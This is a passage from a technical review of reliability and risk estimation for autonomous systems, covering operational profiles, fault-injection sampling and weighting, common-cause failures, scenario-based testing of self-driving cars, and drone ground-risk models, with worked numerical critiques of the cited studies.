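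The method then needs beliefs about how often each situation occurs. It forms separate beliefs about rain, wind and time of day and multiplies them, which treats the three as independent. Rain and wind are not independent, because storms bring both. If it rains 20% of the time and is very windy 20% of the time, multiplying gives 4% for both together, but the true figure might be 10%. The railway model handles such dependencies better. The method then weights each guarantee by the belief that its situation will occur and combines them into one estimate that includes both kinds of uncertainty. When it is unclear which situation the system is in, the method splits the evidence between them. If rain seems 80% likely, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in the rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

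Herd and colleagues first tried this on simulated data. They gave each of the eight situations a known failure rate, started from almost complete uncertainty and ran 5,000 cycles. All eight estimates converged on the true rates, with narrow distributions for common situations and wide ones for rare ones. This confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but it is a weak test of anything more. The simulation used a constant failure rate within each situation, as the method assumes, and revealed the true situation every time, so it did not test the splitting of evidence.

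The second test used a real object detector, YOLOv12, and the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. These are the results for people:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
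| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The combined estimate is also 65.3%, because the weights came from the same images. Its uncertainty is 21 times that of the simple total, but still very small. Estimating each situation separately changes the result only when the mix of situations differs from that in the images. For example, a car that drove half the time in clear daylight and half on rainy nights would have an expected detection rate of about 62%.

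Herd and colleagues recommend more testing or a restriction on use in fog at dawn and dusk, which they group with the situations where detection "appears adequate" but the evidence is thin. This grouping seems to overrate detection in those conditions. By the method's own figures, the detection rate there has a 95% chance of lying between roughly 10% and 44%, well below the rate in clear daylight. The main reason to doubt that range is that the 22 people may have appeared in only a few images, in which case the misses were not independent.

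With so little data, the starting assumption matters. Moving the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the estimate for fog from 21.7% to 28.3%, while the estimate for clear daylight moves by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Errors in labelling the weather matter more. If just 1% of the clear-daylight evidence were mislabelled as fog, the detection rate for fog under the formulas above would double to 51% and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate would be badly wrong but look better supported. This conflicts with the conclusion of Herd and colleagues, who moved evidence from clear daylight into other situations and concluded that such mistakes reduce the method's benefit without making it falsely precise.

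The number of situations is another difficulty, since ten features with three values each would give 59,049 situations, most with no data. The method also never discounts old evidence, so if a detector has got worse since last year, last year's better results would still lower its estimated failure rate.

### Vehicles with different profiles

Two cars of the same model can have very different risk profiles if one commutes on a motorway and the other delivers parcels in a snowy city. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, separates what is common to a fleet from what is specific to each car. Popov, who also led the intersection study described earlier, works with the probability of an accident per mile. This is an incident probability, so it already includes what happens after a component fails, but the same mathematics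 would work for component failures.

The model has one distribution for the accident probability in each kind of road condition and another for the shares of driving that take place in each. The miles driven in each condition are used to update the shares, and those miles and the number of accidents are used to update the probabilities. The two updates are separate, so they can use different data. Popov recommends estimating the shares from each car's own driving and the accident probabilities from the whole fleet's.

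In one of Popov's examples, five cars start with the same beliefs about five road conditions, and each then drives 100 miles without an accident. The third car drives 45 of its miles in the worst condition, which the starting profile put at a tenth of all driving. The accident-free miles slightly improve the estimate for every condition, but the car's mean accident probability, worked out from Popov's figures, still rises from 0.0023 to 0.0030 per mile because the car now appears to do more than a quarter of its driving in the worst condition. With accident probabilities from the whole fleet, the figure is 0.0026 for this car and 0.0019 for the first car, which drove mostly in easier conditions. The manufacturer's fleet average of about 0.0025 doesn't show this difference.

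These probabilities are far higher than any real car's. Popov found no sufficiently detailed data in accident databases from the United States, Britain and Germany, so the examples show how the calculation behaves but do not test its accuracy. The model also assumes that learning about one road condition gives no information about the others. But a single software flaw could affect driving in both rain and snow, and Popov finds that if the probabilities are positively correlated, high overall accident probabilities are more likely than the model implies.

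The railway model fixes a profile in advance, so testers can use it before the system enters service. The other two approaches use data from operation and account for uncertainty about the profile, which matters most for a system that is new to its surroundings.

### Incident counts without exposure

All of these estimates divide failures by some measure of use, which public records of AI incidents mostly lack. If reported incidents double while the miles driven triple, the rate has fallen by a third, but the record shows only the doubling. A change in press coverage could also double reported incidents with no change in actual incidents or miles.

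*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database, which collects incidents mainly from media reports, with California's records of self-driving car collisions. The database had 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025. California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. From 2019 onwards, the database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, and no more than 0.20 after allowing for reporting delays.

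Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion", once using the media reports and once using the official ones. The two classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance, so the media reports were almost no help in identifying the official phase.

The raw count of incidents was flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to decline. Abraham and colleagues take this to mean that growth in driving, not rising risk, explains the number of incidents. However, the decline is not statistically significant. If the true rate had been constant, a trend at least that strong would still have appeared about 27% of the time. Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, so the paper uses the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share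 code. That measures interest in the tools, which may have little to do with how many fakes people make.

Failure counts can mislead even when good mileage data are available. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) analyses 479 disengagements, events in which a car leaves autonomous mode, from tests by four companies in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles, so a ranking by count would have placed Waymo last. Zoox had only 58, but its rate was seven times Waymo's.

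To see whether the companies were improving, Pan and colleagues fitted a Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently at a rate that changes smoothly. The monthly counts should then scatter around the trend with a variance equal to their mean, but Waymo's counts had about twice that variance. Under the Poisson assumption, Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, which was borderline significant. Correcting for the extra scatter raised the standard error from 0.011 to 0.016 and made the trend indistinguishable from zero. The improvements at Cruise, about 7% a month, and Pony AI, about 14%, remained significant after the correction.

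The scatter may arise partly because disengagements come in clusters. A bad software release might cause twenty in a week, which would be closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. Pan and colleagues also suggest changes in the fleet or its routes as possible reasons. Their correction widens the margin of error but doesn't identify the cause. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure because they leave out dangerous driving that nobody interrupted.

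For language-model agents, the equivalent of mileage would be hours of work or number of tool calls. Pan and colleagues find no long-running field record that links agent failures to such a measure. Testers can still use registries of agent incidents to decide which kinds of failure to include in their scenarios, but they have to choose fault rates by other means.

### Expert judgement

Where records are missing, analysts ask people who know the system. An engineer might say that a new sensor will probably fail about once in 1,000 uses. To combine this with later data, the analyst must also ask how many observed uses the opinion should count as. If it counts as one failure in 1,000 uses, and the sensor then fails 20 times in its first 5,000 uses, the combined estimate is 21 failures in 6,000 uses, or one in 286. This is close to the one in 250 that the data alone would give. If the engineer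 had been more confident, and the opinion had counted as 100 failures in 100,000 uses, the combined estimate would be one in 875, still close to the engineer's prediction even though the sensor had failed four times as often as predicted.

Confidence therefore matters as much as the estimate, and people tend to be overconfident about rare events because they seldom find out that they were wrong. Popov gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, where the risk assessment considered tsunamis but judged extreme ones so unlikely that a very high seawall seemed unnecessary. Some quantities are hard to judge at all, and Popov declines to propose a way to elicit how strongly accident probabilities in different road conditions depend on one another, because nobody observes that dependence directly.

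Abraham and colleagues found that automatic analysis of media reports fails, so they propose that panels of experts interpret the reports instead. They try out the reasoning on self-driving cars. Using only the media reports, they identify Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the start of Cruise's deployment there in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023 as the moments when the risk changed. Two of these match shifts in the official data. The evidence is weak because no independent panel took part and the researchers had access to the official data. Their reasoning also assumes that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so it could not detect a case in which one did. Finally, a panel's judgment that a risk is "expanding" does not provide a number to use in a risk calculation.

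### Common causes and cascades

The earlier example of a worn cable showed how much a shared cause can add to the risk. For backup components, the size of the effect depends on the fraction of failures that they share. Suppose a drone has two ways of detecting people, each of which fails once in 1,000 uses, and 5% of each channel's failures come from a power supply that feeds both. The probability of a double failure is then

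0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about once in 20,000 uses, compared with once in a million if the channels were independent. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause. A third channel would cut the independent figure to one in a billion, but if the same power supply fed it too, all three would still fail together about once in 20,000 uses. Money spent on separate power supplies would do far more good.

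Engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model, after the symbol for the shared fraction. The fraction is hard to measure. If it is 5%, an operator should expect about five double failures in 100,000 uses. Few operators have that much experience with a particular pair of channels, so estimates of the fraction usually come from judgement or from similar equipment.

Learned components may fail together because of a shared cause as ordinary as the weather. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of people in clear weather and 10% in rain, it rains a tenth of the time, and their misses are independent in any given weather. Each misses 1.9% of people overall, and multiplying these figures implies that both miss the same person about once in 2,800 cases. The correct figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.1², or about once in 900, because both detectors miss more people when it rains. Similar training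 data would make them miss the same people even more often. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they are independent, and they cite experiments in which agents built on the same language model often failed together.

In a cascade, by contrast, one failure causes the next. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 study that injected errors into a simulated car's object detection and its localisation, the software that works out where the car is. The study modelled each module's error rate as a baseline plus an amount triggered by earlier errors in the other modules. Models that treated the modules as independent fitted the data less well.

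*Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* works out such effects mathematically for a group of agents, such as robots, that are trying to agree on a time to meet. Each agent keeps adjusting its own proposed time towards those of the agents it communicates with, but their messages arrive late and random noise disturbs every proposal. An agent fails when its proposal strays too far from the group's average. Once the group has settled down, the deviations follow a joint normal distribution, and the paper derives its variances and covariances from the communication links, the delay and the strength of the noise. If agent *i* is then found to be off by an amount *y*, the expected deviation of agent *j* is

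(*σᵢⱼ* / *σᵢ*²) *y*

where *σᵢⱼ* is the covariance of the two deviations and *σᵢ*² is the variance of the first. The remaining variance of agent *j* shrinks, because knowing about one agent removes some of the uncertainty about the other. From these two quantities the paper calculates the average value at risk for agent *j*.

The risk to each agent depends on how the network is connected. When the agents form a line and talk only to their neighbours, the risk falls with distance from the failed agent. When every agent talks to every other, they all face the same risk, wherever the failure occurred. The paper also provides a short formula for updating the risk each time another agent fails, without recalculating it from scratch.

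In a group of *n* agents with noise of strength *b* and a delay of *τ*, the variance of each agent's deviation is at least 1.53 *b*²*τ*(*n* − 1)/*n*, however the agents are linked. Doubling the delay therefore doubles this minimum. The paper uses the minimum to derive a lower bound on the risk that one agent's failure creates for another, but the bound is zero, and so uninformative, when the two agents' deviations are negatively correlated.

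These results describe what happens after a failure, so the probability of the first failure has to be estimated separately. In the paper's simulations, the failed agent is four units away from the average. With the stated noise and 20 fully connected agents, a typical deviation would be about 0.003 units, so noise alone would practically never cause such a failure. The cause would have to be something outside the model, such as a broken clock, and an agent with a broken clock might not affect the others as the formula for noise predicts.

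## Choosing which failures to simulate, and when they strike

Each scenario needs both a failure rate and a conditional incident probability, which is the probability of an incident given the failure. Service records rarely contain enough failures to estimate this probability, so analysts usually turn to simulation. They put a failure into a model of the system, run the model and see whether anyone gets hurt. But there are far more possible failures than anyone can simulate.

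Suppose a drone has ten components and each can fail in four ways. If the analyst divides the flight into 30 one-minute slots and distinguishes 20 situations, such as rain over an occupied garden, there are 10 × 4 × 30 × 20 = 24,000 scenarios with a single failure. At one second each, a computer could simulate them all in under seven hours. But failure modes in two different components can be paired in 720 ways, and each of the two failures can strike in any of the 30 slots. Across the 20 situations, that makes about 13 million scenarios, or 150 days of computing. These figures allow only one run per scenario, and estimating a probability takes many runs.

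*Advancing Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Critical Systems Using Python and Time Simulations* (Paulos, Tirone and colleagues, 2026) shows the same growth in a spacecraft thruster with only four valves. The thruster fails if certain pairs of valves stick open or stick closed, and there are six such combinations. Splitting the mission into two phases raises the number to 24, because each of the two failures can happen in either phase. A third phase would raise it to 54.

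The crude bound used earlier lets analysts discard many pairs without simulating them. Even if every independent double failure of the drone's camera and radio link injured someone, the pair would add 10⁻⁶, about a quarter of the drone's total risk, and pairs of rarer failures would add much less. The argument is even stronger for random errors in computer memory. In *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk consider a program that runs for one second and uses a megabyte of memory. The probability of one bit flipping during the run is about 10⁻¹³, and of two flipping independently about 10⁻²⁶, so they inject only one fault per run. Analysts must still keep pairs of failures with a common cause, because the bound assumes independence.

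Even single faults can be too numerous to test exhaustively. That one-second program has 8.4 × 10¹⁵ combinations of bit and moment, and Schirmeier and colleagues calculate that testing them all would take about 266 million years of computing.

### Starting from the failure

Making the failure happen in every simulation reduces the number of simulations needed the most. The drone's camera fails on one flight in 1,000, and about one failure in 270 injures someone. A simulator that flew ordinary missions would therefore need about 270,000 flights, on average, to produce one injury caused by a camera failure. If every simulated flight includes a camera failure, it needs about 270. The analyst then multiplies the injury rate in these flights by the failure probability, 0.001, to get the risk per flight.

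One injury is too little evidence for a precise estimate. A standard error of 10% requires about 100 injuries, which would take 27,000 simulations with a failure in each, or 27 million ordinary flights. Including a failure in every simulation reduces the number needed by a factor of one over the failure probability. The reduction is therefore greatest for the most reliable components, which almost never fail in ordinary simulations.

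The simulator still has to reach the moment of failure. *Checkpoint Placement for Systematic Fault-Injection Campaigns* (2023) explains that a test platform normally resets the program and runs it without faults up to the point of injection, so a late fault takes longer to simulate than an early one. Saving the system's state at intervals avoids much of this repetition, because a run can start from a saved state shortly before the failure. This helps with the drone, whose most dangerous failures come in the last five minutes.

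### Modes, phases and sample times

NASA's fmdtools, an open-source Python toolkit, automates this kind of simulation. *Fmdtools A Fault Propagation Toolkit for Resilience Assessment in Early Design* (Hulse, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) presents it as a tool for comparing designs at an early stage and demonstrates it on a multi-rotor drone.

The tutorial in NASA's *Defining Fault Sampling Approaches in fmdtools* (2024) uses a small rover as its example. The analyst first lists the failure modes of each part. The rover's power supply can short-circuit, lose its charge completely or run low. The first two modes each have a rate of 10⁻⁵. Short circuits happen only while the supply is delivering power, and complete loss of charge only while it is off. The third mode has no stated rate or phase of operation.

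The toolkit then runs the mission without faults to find out when each phase occurs. The supply is off at step 0 and delivers power from step 1 to step 112. Combining a moment near the middle of each phase (steps 0 and 56) with each of the three modes gives six scenarios. Two put a mode in the wrong phase, so their rate is zero and the analyst removes them. The simulator runs the other four. After a short circuit at step 56, the battery drains ten times as fast and is empty by step 100, although the fault-free mission lasts until step 112.

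To get from these runs to a risk, the analyst multiplies each outcome by the probability of its scenario and adds the products:

*R*_F ≈ Σ *λₘ* *dₖ* *qₘₖ*

*R*_F is the part of the risk that comes from failures, *λₘ* is the rate of failure mode *m*, *dₖ* is the duration of phase *k*, and *qₘₖ* is the probability of an incident if mode *m* occurs in phase *k*. The sum approximates the integral over time given earlier when failures are rare enough that we can ignore the survival factor.

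The rates in NASA's tutorial need adjusting before they can be used in this sum. When the analyst samples a short circuit at steps 2, 5 and 10, each of the three scenarios carries the full rate of 10⁻⁵, so adding them up would count the same fault three times. The mode without a stated rate gets a default of one, which would make it 100,000 times as common as a short circuit. These problems don't matter to a designer who only wants to see what can happen, but they would make a risk estimate badly wrong.

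### Sampling the moment of failure

The choice of moments can matter more than the number of runs. The table compares several choices of when the drone's camera fails, using the earlier figures of ten minutes over a depot, fifteen over farmland and five over a town. It assumes that the analyst knows the exact injury probability at each moment sampled. The correct figure is 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per flight.

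| Moments of failure simulated | Estimated injuries per flight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One, at minute 15 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ | 37 times too low |
| Five, evenly spaced | 4.44 × 10⁻⁶ | 19% too high |
| Six, evenly spaced | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | None |
| Seven, evenly spaced | 3.20 × 10⁻⁶ | 14% too low |
| Ten, evenly spaced | 4.35 × 10⁻⁶ | 17% too high |
| One per phase, simple average | 7.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 89% too high |
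| One per phase, weighted by duration | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | None |

Halfway through the flight is a poor time for a single test, because at minute 15 the drone is over farmland, where a failure does the least harm. The five evenly spaced failures, at minutes 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27, each represent six minutes of flight, so the town counts for six minutes when the drone spends only five there. Using ten moments barely helps, because two of them fall over the town and together still represent six minutes. Six moments give the right answer only by luck, since each represents five minutes and all three phases happen to last a multiple of five minutes.

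Simulating one failure per phase and weighting it by the phase's length gives an exact result because the injury probability is constant within each phase, such as the time over the town. If the probability rose steadily during a phase, a failure in the middle would still give the correct average, so the middle is a good moment to sample. One moment isn't enough if the probability follows a curve or jumps partway through.

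Picking the moments at random works badly with so few runs. With five random moments, there is a 40% chance that none falls over the town, in which case the estimate is at least 3.7 times too low. Reducing the standard error to 10% would take nearly 400 random moments.

These errors all come from the sudden changes in danger at minutes 10 and 25. An analyst who knows where the changes are can place the phases around them, but a new design can move them. If the operator chooses a route that reaches the town at minute 22, the risk from camera failures rises to 5.71 × 10⁻⁶, and an analyst who kept the old weights would underestimate it by 35%. Working out the phases again from a new fault-free run after every design change is safer. Some jumps are also unrelated to the map. For example, if the drone can fly home only while its battery is more than 40% full, the danger may jump when the charge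 falls below that level.

Weighting by duration also assumes that a failure is equally likely at any time. In the thruster simulation by Paulos and colleagues, the valves become more likely to fail as they age. Over a three-year mission, about 90% of the simulated failures come from the six combinations in which both valves stick during the second phase. With a low, constant failure rate and phases of equal length, those six combinations would account for about a quarter of the failures.

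The model by Paulos and colleagues may predict too few early failures. In one check, it produced no failures in a million trials for a component that would have failed about 1,000 times at a constant failure rate. They conclude that the constant rate is unrealistic. But manufacturing defects do cause some early failures, and an analyst who adopted their model would have little reason to simulate them.

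In software, the effect of a failure can depend on when it occurs in a sequence of events. A network link that drops between a payment and its confirmation can cause a double charge, while the same failure a minute later may have no effect. *SequenceFI* (2026) describes a tool that triggers faults within chosen time windows in microservices, the small programs that make up many online services. Its evaluation includes a check that the faults do not fire too early.

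### Generating failure modes

All of this requires a list of failure modes, and people who write such lists tend to think of clean breaks, such as a motor that stops. Hulse and Irshad (2022), in *Synthetic Fault Mode Generation for Resilience Analysis and Failure Mechanism Discovery*, instead generated failures for the wheels and motors of a simulated rover. They described the drive system's condition with three numbers, which measured friction, the rover's ability to turn power into forward movement, and its drift from the intended heading. Any combination in which at least one number differs from its normal value is a possible failure mode. Ten values for each number would give about 1,000 combinations, and adding a fourth number would give about 10,000.

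The rover had to follow a line around a bend, and it crashed if it strayed more than a metre from the line. Hulse and Irshad compared three lists of failures, all striking at the same moment in the middle of the turn. The first contained a few modes chosen by hand, such as a stuck wheel or a disconnected motor. The second combined a few values of each number, and the third covered the whole range of values in fine steps. By the paper's summary, the lists had 5, 35 and 1,099 scenarios and took 0.24, 0.96 and 35 seconds to simulate. (Its breakdown by outcome adds up to only 24 scenarios for the second list and 990 for the third.)

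In 919 of those 990 runs, the rover stopped near where the fault struck, so most of the extra computing produced near-duplicates. The other 71 were more informative. The rover's final positions formed six clusters. The hand-picked failures reached three of them, and the second list reached four. With certain amounts of drift, the rover turned around and followed the line backwards. A designer who had seen only the hand-picked failures might tell the rover to shut down whenever it strays too far from the line, but a rover following the line backwards would never trigger that rule.

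The runs do not give the probability of these outcomes, because Hulse and Irshad assigned no likelihoods to the combinations. They point out that an outcome that needs a narrow range of drift could be very rare, or quite common if real faults tend to fall in that range. The share of runs that end in a crash also depends on how the values are spaced, so using finer steps for large drifts would change that share even if the rover stayed the same.

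### Searching for dangerous failures

Most runs in an exhaustive grid simulate failures that turn out alike, so some testers search for the dangerous ones directly. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes DriveFI, an early tool for doing this with self-driving cars. It lists 41 ways to corrupt one variable in the driving software for a single camera frame, such as setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting an obstacle. A simulated drive had 2,400 frames, which gave 98,400 possible faults. Simulating them all at nine minutes each would have taken 615 days (although the paper also gives 272 days).

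DriveFI avoids most of these simulations by predicting their results. It uses a quantity called the safety potential:

*δ* = *d*_safe − *d*_stop

Here *d*_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe as long as *δ* is positive. DriveFI first records a drive without faults. For each possible fault, a statistical model of the driving software predicts the car's position, speed and direction one step later, and DriveFI recalculates *δ*. Jha and colleagues trained this model on normal drives and on drives with random faults. DriveFI selects a fault for full simulation if *δ* was positive without the fault and is zero or negative with it.

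In less than four hours, DriveFI found 561 such faults in three simulated drives. Full simulation took about 54 more hours and confirmed that 460 of them were hazardous, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. These 460 were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames, including moments when the software first detected a pedestrian. Jha and colleagues report a 3,690-fold speedup, which compares 615 days with four hours and leaves out the confirming simulations. Including them reduces the speedup to about 250-fold.

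By comparison, 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards, although some faults that lasted for many frames did. If the 5,000 had been drawn at random from the same list as the 561, they should have included about eight of the confirmed hazards. Part of the difference may be that the random experiments also included errors in the graphics processor, only about 2% of which changed the commands to the steering, throttle or brakes.

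### From search results to probabilities

Of the 561 faults DriveFI selected, 460 (82%) proved hazardous. That percentage measures how well DriveFI predicts hazards, not the probability of a hazard in use. A better search would raise it without making the car more dangerous. To estimate the risk, the analyst also needs to know how often each fault occurs in use.

Importance sampling makes it possible to concentrate on dangerous failures and still estimate a probability. The tester deliberately picks some scenarios more often than they would occur, then gives each result a weight that corrects for this:

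*q̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) *π*(*xᵢ*) / *g*(*xᵢ*)

The sum runs over *n* simulated failures. The indicator *h*(*xᵢ*) is one if failure *xᵢ* leads to an incident and zero otherwise, *π*(*xᵢ*) is the probability of that failure among real failures, and *g*(*xᵢ*) is the probability that the tester picks it.

Suppose a tester simulates 100,000 failures of the drone's camera, with 60,000 over the town and 20,000 each over the depot and farmland. On average, people would be injured in 1,200 cases over the town, 20 over the depot and 2 over farmland. The raw injury rate is 1.2%, more than three times the true figure, because only a sixth of real failures happen over the town. To correct for this, the tester gives each injury case over the town a weight of (1/6)/0.6, or about 0.28, each one over the depot a weight of 1.67, and each one over farmland a weight of 2.5. The weighted total is about 372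 cases in 100,000 failures, which is the correct 0.37%. The variance of this estimate is less than half of what the tester would get by simulating 100,000 failures at ordinary times.

The method can give unreliable estimates when a weight is very large. If the tester had placed only 100 of the 100,000 failures over farmland, each injury there would count as 500, and a single unlucky run could more than double the estimate. Weighting also cannot correct for scenarios that the tester never picks. A tester who simulated failures only over the town would miss all the injuries elsewhere, about 10% of the total.

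DriveFI has this second problem, because Jha and colleagues did not simulate the faults it rejected. Suppose they had tested a random 2,000 of the roughly 294,600 rejected faults and found two hazardous. Each of the 2,000 would represent about 147 rejected faults, so the search would have missed an estimated 295 hazards, and the total would be about 755 instead of 460. If all the faults on the list were equally likely, the conditional probability of a hazard would be about 0.26%. That assumption is also doubtful, since nobody has shown that a throttle command jumps to its maximum as often as an obstacle disappears.

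### Mistakes in the weighting

Schirmeier and colleagues found that researchers who test software against memory errors often weight their results incorrectly. Many use a sensible shortcut based on when a program writes and reads each value. If it writes a value to memory and reads it seven cycles later, a flipped bit has the same effect in any of those cycles, so one experiment can represent all seven. In a small example with 108 possible faults, the shortcut leaves eight experiments, and the faults those experiments don't represent are known to be harmless.

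Suppose four of the eight experiments end in failure. Each failed experiment represents seven faults, so 28 of the 108 possible faults cause a failure and the program survives 74.1% of them. Counting experiments instead of faults would wrongly give 50%. The simple average over the drone's three phases contains the same mistake. In real test programs, Schirmeier and colleagues found that leaving out the weights changed the survival rate by 9 to 33 percentage points.

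A related mistake is to apply the shortcut first and then sample randomly from the remaining experiments. This gives a value that sits in memory for two cycles the same chance of selection as one that sits there for two million. The tester should sample from all the original faults and use the shortcut only to avoid repeating equivalent experiments.

The mix of faults recorded in a test can also differ from the mix the test was designed to inject. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports an experiment that injected faults into the tools of language-model agents, choosing the type of fault according to stated weights. The 1,905 faults logged across 395 runs did not match those weights, because a permanent fault recurs on every later tool call. The first fault in each run did match. For a risk estimate, a permanent fault is one failure however many calls it affects,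 so the analyst should count runs rather than logged faults.

The survival rate, which engineers call fault coverage, is an unreliable way to compare two programs even when the weights are correct. Schirmeier and colleagues show this with a program that prints "Hi". It takes eight cycles, and 48 of its 128 possible faults cause a failure, so its coverage is 62.5%. They then add four instructions at the beginning that do nothing. The number of possible faults rises to 192, the same 48 cause a failure, and coverage rises to 75%. The program is no safer, because the new instructions only add time in which faults are harmless.

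The same thing happened with a real protection method that used checksums and duplicate data. It raised one program's coverage from 87.1% to 98.8%, but the number of faults that caused a failure rose almost sixfold. Each fault was about a tenth as likely to cause a failure, but the protected program took 32 times as long to run and used nearly twice as much memory, which exposed it to about 61 times as many faults. The same method hardly slowed down another program, and its failures fell by a factor of about 1,600.

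Schirmeier and colleagues recommend comparing the total number of faults that cause a failure, because for rare faults this number is proportional to the probability of failure per run. Coverage describes only what happens after a fault, so it leaves out any change in how often faults occur. For example, if a drone operator left the camera on for an extra half hour in the depot after each flight, the share of camera failures that injure someone would fall by half, but the number of people injured would stay the same.

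### Scenario tests for vehicles

Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem when they test difficult traffic scenarios, whether or not a component fails in them. They use these tests because demonstrating a low accident rate through ordinary driving would take millions or even billions of miles. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests leave the remaining risk unknown, even after a developer has covered every type of scenario on a list.

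Zhao and colleagues propose to measure the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario, where "failure" can mean a crash, a near miss or any other safety event. The calculation is the same as the earlier average over the operational profile, but with types of scenario in place of situations. Coverage of 100% means only that the developer ran at least one test of every type, so it doesn't give the failure probability for each type or that type's share of driving.

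Finding more bugs doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the bugs would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred of these could do less good than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

They use a simple model to compare difficult scenarios with ordinary driving. A car has one flaw, which causes a failure in a fraction *q* of ordinary scenarios, and the developer fixes it once a test reveals it. After *t* tests drawn from ordinary driving, the expected probability of failure is *q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ. After *t* difficult scenarios that each reveal the flaw with probability *d*, it is *q*(1 − *d*)ᵗ. Difficult scenarios are therefore better only if *d* is greater than *q*. For a flaw that affects one ordinary scenario in 1,000, a thousand ordinary tests reduce the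 expected probability from 0.001 to about 0.00037. A thousand difficult scenarios reduce it to about 0.000007 if they reveal the flaw five times as often as ordinary tests, but only to about 0.0008 if they reveal it a fifth as often.

Testing on difficult scenarios can work less well than testing in ordinary driving if the developer runs too few tests where the flaw appears. Suppose there are 100 types of scenario, the developer divides the tests equally among them, and the flaw appears in only one type. That type gets ten times as many tests as it would in ordinary driving if it makes up 0.1% of driving, but only a tenth as many if it makes up 10%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. The model assumes that every repair works and introduces no new flaws, which makes both approaches look better than they would in practice.

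Most of these tests take place in simulators, so the estimate also depends on how closely the simulator matches the road. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking whether the two give similar failure probabilities. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The example requires 95% confidence that the two probabilities differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises the confidence to 91%. An improved simulator with 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios just meets the requirement.

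The developer then runs 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and obtains a near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. This range is narrow because the developer can run so many simulations, but it describes only the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are consistent with a rate of about 2% to 5%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small road sample can mislead, that relative error often matters more than absolute error, and that their calculation does not work for rare failures. The drone illustrates all three problems. Only 0.37% of its camera failures injure someone, so a simulator in which nobody ever got hurt would be well within the two-point tolerance.

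## When harm depends on where the failure happens

The drone calculations used invented injury probabilities for the depot, the farmland and the town. Published models estimate such figures from the way a drone falls and the number of people underneath. The simplest of them divide the airspace into cells and multiply three probabilities for each cell. Betti Sorbelli, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Multi-Layer Framework for BVLoS Drone Operation*, a preliminary design for flights beyond the operator's sight, write the risk for a drone in cell *c* as

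*R*(*c*) = *P*_event(*c*) × *P*_impact(*c*) × *P*_fatality(*c*)

Here *P*_event is the probability that the drone crashes, *P*_impact the probability that a crash hits a person, and *P*_fatality the probability that the impact kills that person. If the crash counts as the failure and a death as the incident, the conditional incident probability is the product of the last two factors. But a drone with a failed component doesn't always crash, so a model that starts from component failures also needs a term for recovery.

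### How a drone falls

Gao, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Developing 3D Virtual Safety Risk Terrain for UAS Operations*, include that term, which they found in none of the earlier risk maps they reviewed. They treat the failure mode, the recovery and the landing point as random, and let the result vary with the drone's position, its height and the time of day. Their risk for one patch of ground is a product of six terms:

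*R* = *P*_F × *P*_R × *P*_G × *P*_S × *P*_H × *E*

*P*_F is the probability of a given failure mode, and *P*_R is the probability that the drone does not recover from it. *P*_G is the probability that it then lands on this patch. *P*_S describes the energy of the impact, *P*_H is the probability that this energy causes a stated level of injury, and *E* measures how many people are on the patch at that hour.

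Gao and colleagues apply the formula to a 25-kilogram delivery drone above a few blocks of downtown Chicago, which they divide into two-metre squares. They consider only a complete loss of control, the worst failure mode, and assume it happens at most once in 100,000 flight hours. Without a parachute, the drone never recovers. With one, its assumed chance of avoiding a crash rises from 0.2% at a height of 40 metres to 21% at 45 metres and almost 50% at 50 metres, where it levels off.

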